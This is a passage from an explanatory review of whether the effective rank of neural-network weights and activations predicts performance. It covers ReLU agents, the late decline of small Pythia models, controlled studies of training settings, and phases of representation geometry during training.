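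The copying agents are also evidence that bootstrapping isn't the only cause of collapse. They don't bootstrap, yet their effective rank collapsed when the learning rate was high enough.

Low effective rank can also mean different things at different points in training. In ReLU agents, it first fell within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit, without harming performance. It then rose as the agents learned more complex behaviour. In some runs it later collapsed again, often to 1, and the score usually collapsed too. After the same number of steps, an agent with a low learning rate may still be in the first stage, while one with a high learning rate has reached the last. Both have low effective rank, but only the second has lost abilities it once had. Dead units explain the late collapse but not the early fall, when few units were dead.

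Effective rank was still useful for choosing among ReLU networks that differed only in learning rate. After 2 million training steps, choosing the learning rate with the highest effective rank gave an average regret of 0.24, where lower is better, while choosing the one with the fewest dead units gave 0.45. After 20 million steps, effective rank gave 0.40 and dead units gave 0.25, so the better criterion depended on the length of training. The broad comparison rules out effective rank as a general predictor, but it doesn't rule out harm from a severe collapse, since a ReLU network whose units are nearly all dead represents different situations almost identically.

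### The late decline of small Pythia models

A similar debate followed about language models. The developers of the Pythia models released many checkpoints, or saved copies, from each training run. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that the loss (the error in predicting the next token) began to rise late in training in models with up to 410 million parameters. They call this drop in performance saturation. Pythia-160M's accuracy on SciQ science questions fell from 79.6% at the best checkpoint to 73.4% at the last.

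The spectrum of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into token scores, changed abruptly at about the same time. Its singular values had been growing more equal, and then one became much larger than the rest. Godey and colleagues tracked this with "singular entropy", which is ln *d* minus the Shannon entropy of the singular values after they are normalized to sum to 1, where *d* is the width. The entropy rank is therefore *d* × exp(−singular entropy), so it falls from about 90% of the width to about 50% if singular entropy rises from 0.1 to 0.7.

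Their explanation is the softmax bottleneck. A table of the model's scores for every text and every token is the product of the activations and the unembedding matrix, so its strict rank is at most *d*. If predicting language well needs a higher rank, a narrow model can't do it however long it trains. To find the rank needed, they froze several pretrained models and trained new unembedding matrices of limited rank on top. Performance worsened once the rank fell below about 1,000.

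This is good evidence that narrow models have a handicap. But a model's width stays the same throughout training, so the handicap alone can't explain why performance peaks and then declines. The experiment limited strict rank, whereas the late change in Pythia was in effective rank. The main evidence that the change in effective rank causes the decline is that both happen at about the same time.

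### What happens when the settings vary

Kulkarni and colleagues trained their 108 models on the same text collection as Pythia. The models came in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings, with widths from 64 to 768. For each size, they started from a baseline and changed the batch size, weight decay (a rule that shrinks the weights slightly at each step), learning rate, final learning rate or number of training tokens. They computed the entropy rank of the unembedding matrix from its singular values and expressed it as a percentage of its maximum.

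| Setting increased | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, from 32 to 512 sequences | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Weight decay, from 0.01 to 0.5 | Rises | Lowest with weak decay in the smallest models, moderate decay in larger ones |
| Final learning rate, from 0 to 10% of the peak | Rises | Rises |
| Training tokens, from 8 to 128 billion | Rises | Falls |

Effective rank and loss can therefore move in the same direction or in opposite directions, depending on which setting changes. The learning rate had a strong effect on loss but little on effective rank. The 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5 had effective ranks from 40% to 80%.

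The number of training steps may explain part of the batch-size result. All the models in that comparison saw 8 billion tokens, so those with the smallest batches took about 122,000 steps and those with the largest took about 7,600. A random matrix with 50,000 rows and a few hundred columns has nearly equal singular values, so its effective rank is close to 100%. A model that has taken few steps may have both a high effective rank and a high loss because its weights are still close to their random starting values. The comparison of token budgets also can't separate the effect of budget from that of batch size, because the larger budgets came with larger batches.

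### How much of the correlation survives

The table below gives rank correlations between the effective rank of the unembedding matrix and the loss. A negative value means that models with higher effective rank tended to have lower loss.

| Loss measured on | No controls | Controlling for training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Program code | −0.67 | −0.13 |
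| Text like the training data, after quantisation | −0.69 | −0.21 |
| Program code, after quantisation | −0.66 | −0.22 |
| Mathematical text, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | −0.18 |
| Text like the training data, after fine-tuning on mathematics | −0.63 | −0.18 |

Quantisation rounds the weights so they take up less memory. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of texts. The last row reports a test of forgetting, which measures how well a model still predicts ordinary text after fine-tuning.

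Most of each correlation disappears under the control, and only the two quantisation results remain statistically significant. The margin of error is about 0.2 either way, so a modest relation is still possible in every row. Another table in the paper gives −0.26 instead of −0.13 for the first row, without explanation. As listed, all five sets of settings include the same baseline, so the sample has 14 different combinations per size instead of 18.

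The control also can't show what effective rank would do if the settings stayed fixed, because the study wasn't designed to compare models that share every setting but differ in effective rank. The linear adjustment leaves only random variation and any nonlinear effects, such as the effect of batch size on loss. But the regression shows that effective rank adds little to a prediction once the settings are known. In another test, adding effective rank to model size, computing power and token count didn't improve predictions of loss for models left out of the fit.

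The relation may be stronger in larger models. Among models of the same size, the correlation after controls was close to zero at 4 and 8 million parameters but −0.48 at 75 million. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that their small models were more often trained with batches that were too large, which kept effective rank high while the loss got worse. They mark the −0.48 as significant, but with 18 models and four or five control variables, the 95% interval is roughly −0.8 to 0.1.

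### Can a model have low rank without declining?

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the explanation for Pythia's decline by training a 14-million-parameter model that differed from Pythia-14M in only one way: it ran each layer's attention and small feed-forward network one after the other instead of in parallel. Late in training, Pythia-14M's loss rose and its effective rank dropped sharply, but the new model showed neither change. A second version, trained on fewer tokens with small batches, ended with a much lower effective rank, but its loss still didn't rise.

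Low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause the decline. The paper also concludes that low effective rank isn't necessary, but this comparison doesn't include a model that declined while its effective rank stayed high. An abrupt collapse could still be harmful, because effective rank fell suddenly in Pythia but gradually in the second version.

Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that parallel attention contributes to the problem. It can't be the whole cause, because the order of the training data matters too. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, retrained Pythia models with the original settings and a fixed set of text samples, changing only the order of the samples. With random order, singular entropy rose sharply late in training in models with up to 160 million parameters. Sorting the samples by word frequency, the age at which people learn the words,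 or verb variety reduced these spikes. Sorting also changed when the models saw different kinds of text, such as code and medical abstracts, so the benefit may not come from these linguistic features.

### Why rounding the weights is different

A model's predictions don't determine the effective rank of its unembedding matrix, just as they don't determine the angles that Park and colleagues studied. If the matrix has full strict rank, even with a collapsed spectrum, an invertible transformation can make all its singular values equal without changing the model's predictions. Low effective rank can therefore do harm only through something the transformation changes, such as how the model learns from further training or responds to rounding.

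This may be why quantisation gave the clearest results. Among the 4-million-parameter models, loss after quantisation rose almost steadily as effective rank fell. Those trained with weak weight decay had a very low effective rank, yet they predicted well before quantisation and badly afterwards. At 75 million parameters, the pattern was inconsistent. Weak weight decay could also raise loss after quantisation by letting some weights grow so large that rounding loses the detail in the smaller ones.

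### Weights are not activations

The unembedding matrix's weights are the same for every input, so its effective rank doesn't describe a cloud of activations. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore also measured the effective rank of the last token's activations at the final layer. It was higher than that of the unembedding matrix, varied much less between models, and barely changed with batch size. The two effective ranks showed little relation to each other, so a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

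For these activations, effective rank correlated positively with loss (0.77). Adjusting linearly for model size and number of training tokens reduced the correlation to −0.01. Controlling for all the training settings gave −0.12, which wasn't significant.

### Phases of effective rank during training

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, make a stronger case that effective rank matters. They followed Pythia and OLMo-2 models with up to 12 billion parameters through training. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 15,000 web texts and used eigenvalues to compute the entropy rank of the last token's activations.

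Effective rank collapsed during the first steps, while the learning rate was still rising. It then grew two- to threefold and later shrank again. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar early collapse and partial recovery in three Pythia models. In the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, it also reports a late decline of only about 7%, from 520 to 484.

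Li and colleagues link these phases to different abilities. During the expansion, Pythia's predictions came to resemble those from a simple count of which words follow short phrases in the training text. The resemblance peaked near the end of that phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during the contraction that followed, while accuracy on SciQ rose in both phases. Over all checkpoints, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank ranged from −0.62 to −0.89 in six models.

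Training time is an obvious confounder here, as it was when Hazratian and Zia compared saved copies of an image classifier. Successive checkpoints of one model are also far from independent, so the very small *p*-values overstate the evidence. SciQ accuracy rose as effective rank rose and kept rising as effective rank fell, so a single effect of effective rank on accuracy can't explain the whole pattern.

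The researchers also tested Pythia-1B on SciQ after removing directions from its activations. Accuracy fell from 84% to 23%, about chance with four options, when they kept only the ten strongest principal directions, but it was 85% when they removed those ten and kept the rest. The model therefore needs many weak directions, but a higher effective rank isn't necessarily better. If a spectrum has 2,048 eigenvalues that fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, removing the top ten raises the entropy rank from about 280 to 770. If Pythia's spectrum is similar, removing them more than doubled its effective rank with hardly any change in accuracy.

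Training after the main run also changed effective rank. Fine-tuning on example answers raised it, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. After the reinforcement learning, a model solved more competition mathematics problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256. Li and colleagues suggest that the lower effective rank reflects a narrower range of solutions. The reinforcement learning also changed the model's outputs directly, so the drop in effective rank could be a by-product.

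### Weighing the two designs

| | Li and colleagues | Kulkarni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Object measured | Final-layer activations | Mainly the unembedding matrix |
| Largest model | 12 billion parameters | 75 million parameters |
| What varies | Time within each training run | Settings between training runs |
| Outcome | Memorisation and question answering | Mainly loss |
| Main weakness | Training time isn't controlled | Effective rank doesn't vary separately from the settings |

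The findings are compatible, because effective rank can pass through the same phases in most training runs while its final value depends on the settings. Li and colleagues' design is better for studying when abilities appear, and it covers models large enough to have them. Because they used released models and didn't vary batch size or weight decay, they can't show whether changing these settings would change when the phases occur without changing when the abilities appear. Kulkarni and colleagues' design is better for judging whether effective rank can help choose between finished models, and the evidence on that question is mostly negative.

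Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational. They built a simplified model that went through all three phases, but only when some tokens were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than tokens. When either condition was missing, effective rank grew and then levelled off. The phases can therefore come from the training data and the training objective alone, which leaves open whether changing effective rank would change what a model can do.

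### Why training settings need their own control

Controlling for effective rank removes only the part of a training setting's influence that effective rank captures. Suppose batch size correlates at 0.7 with both a geometric property and accuracy, and at 0.6 with effective rank, and nothing else connects the three. The property and accuracy then correlate at 0.49. Controlling for effective rank reduces this only to 0.38, while controlling for batch size reduces it to zero.

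Several training settings also affect effective rank, so controlling for it alone can create a correlation between unrelated quantities. Suppose batch size and weight decay vary independently, and each correlates with effective rank at 0.6. If the geometric property correlates at 0.8 with batch size only, and accuracy at 0.8 with weight decay only, the property and accuracy are unrelated. But among models of equal effective rank, those with larger batches tend to have weaker weight decay. Controlling for effective rank therefore produces a partial correlation of −0.30 between the property and accuracy.

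The simplest remedy is to compare models trained with the same settings. Where settings differ, the analysis should include batch size, weight decay, learning rate and its schedule, and the number of tokens and steps alongside effective rank. Treating each batch size as a separate category helps, because a straight line can't capture a loss that falls and then rises as batch size grows. Training several models per combination of settings, each from different random starting weights, would show how much effective rank varies under fixed settings. If it hardly varies, researchers would need to change it directly, for example with a penalty that targets a chosen dimension, and check that the penalty doesn't affect performance other than through effective rank.

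Controlling for training settings is safer in one respect than controlling for dimension, because researchers choose the settings before training begins, so the settings can't mediate a geometric property's effect. But holding them fixed may leave little variation in the property to study.
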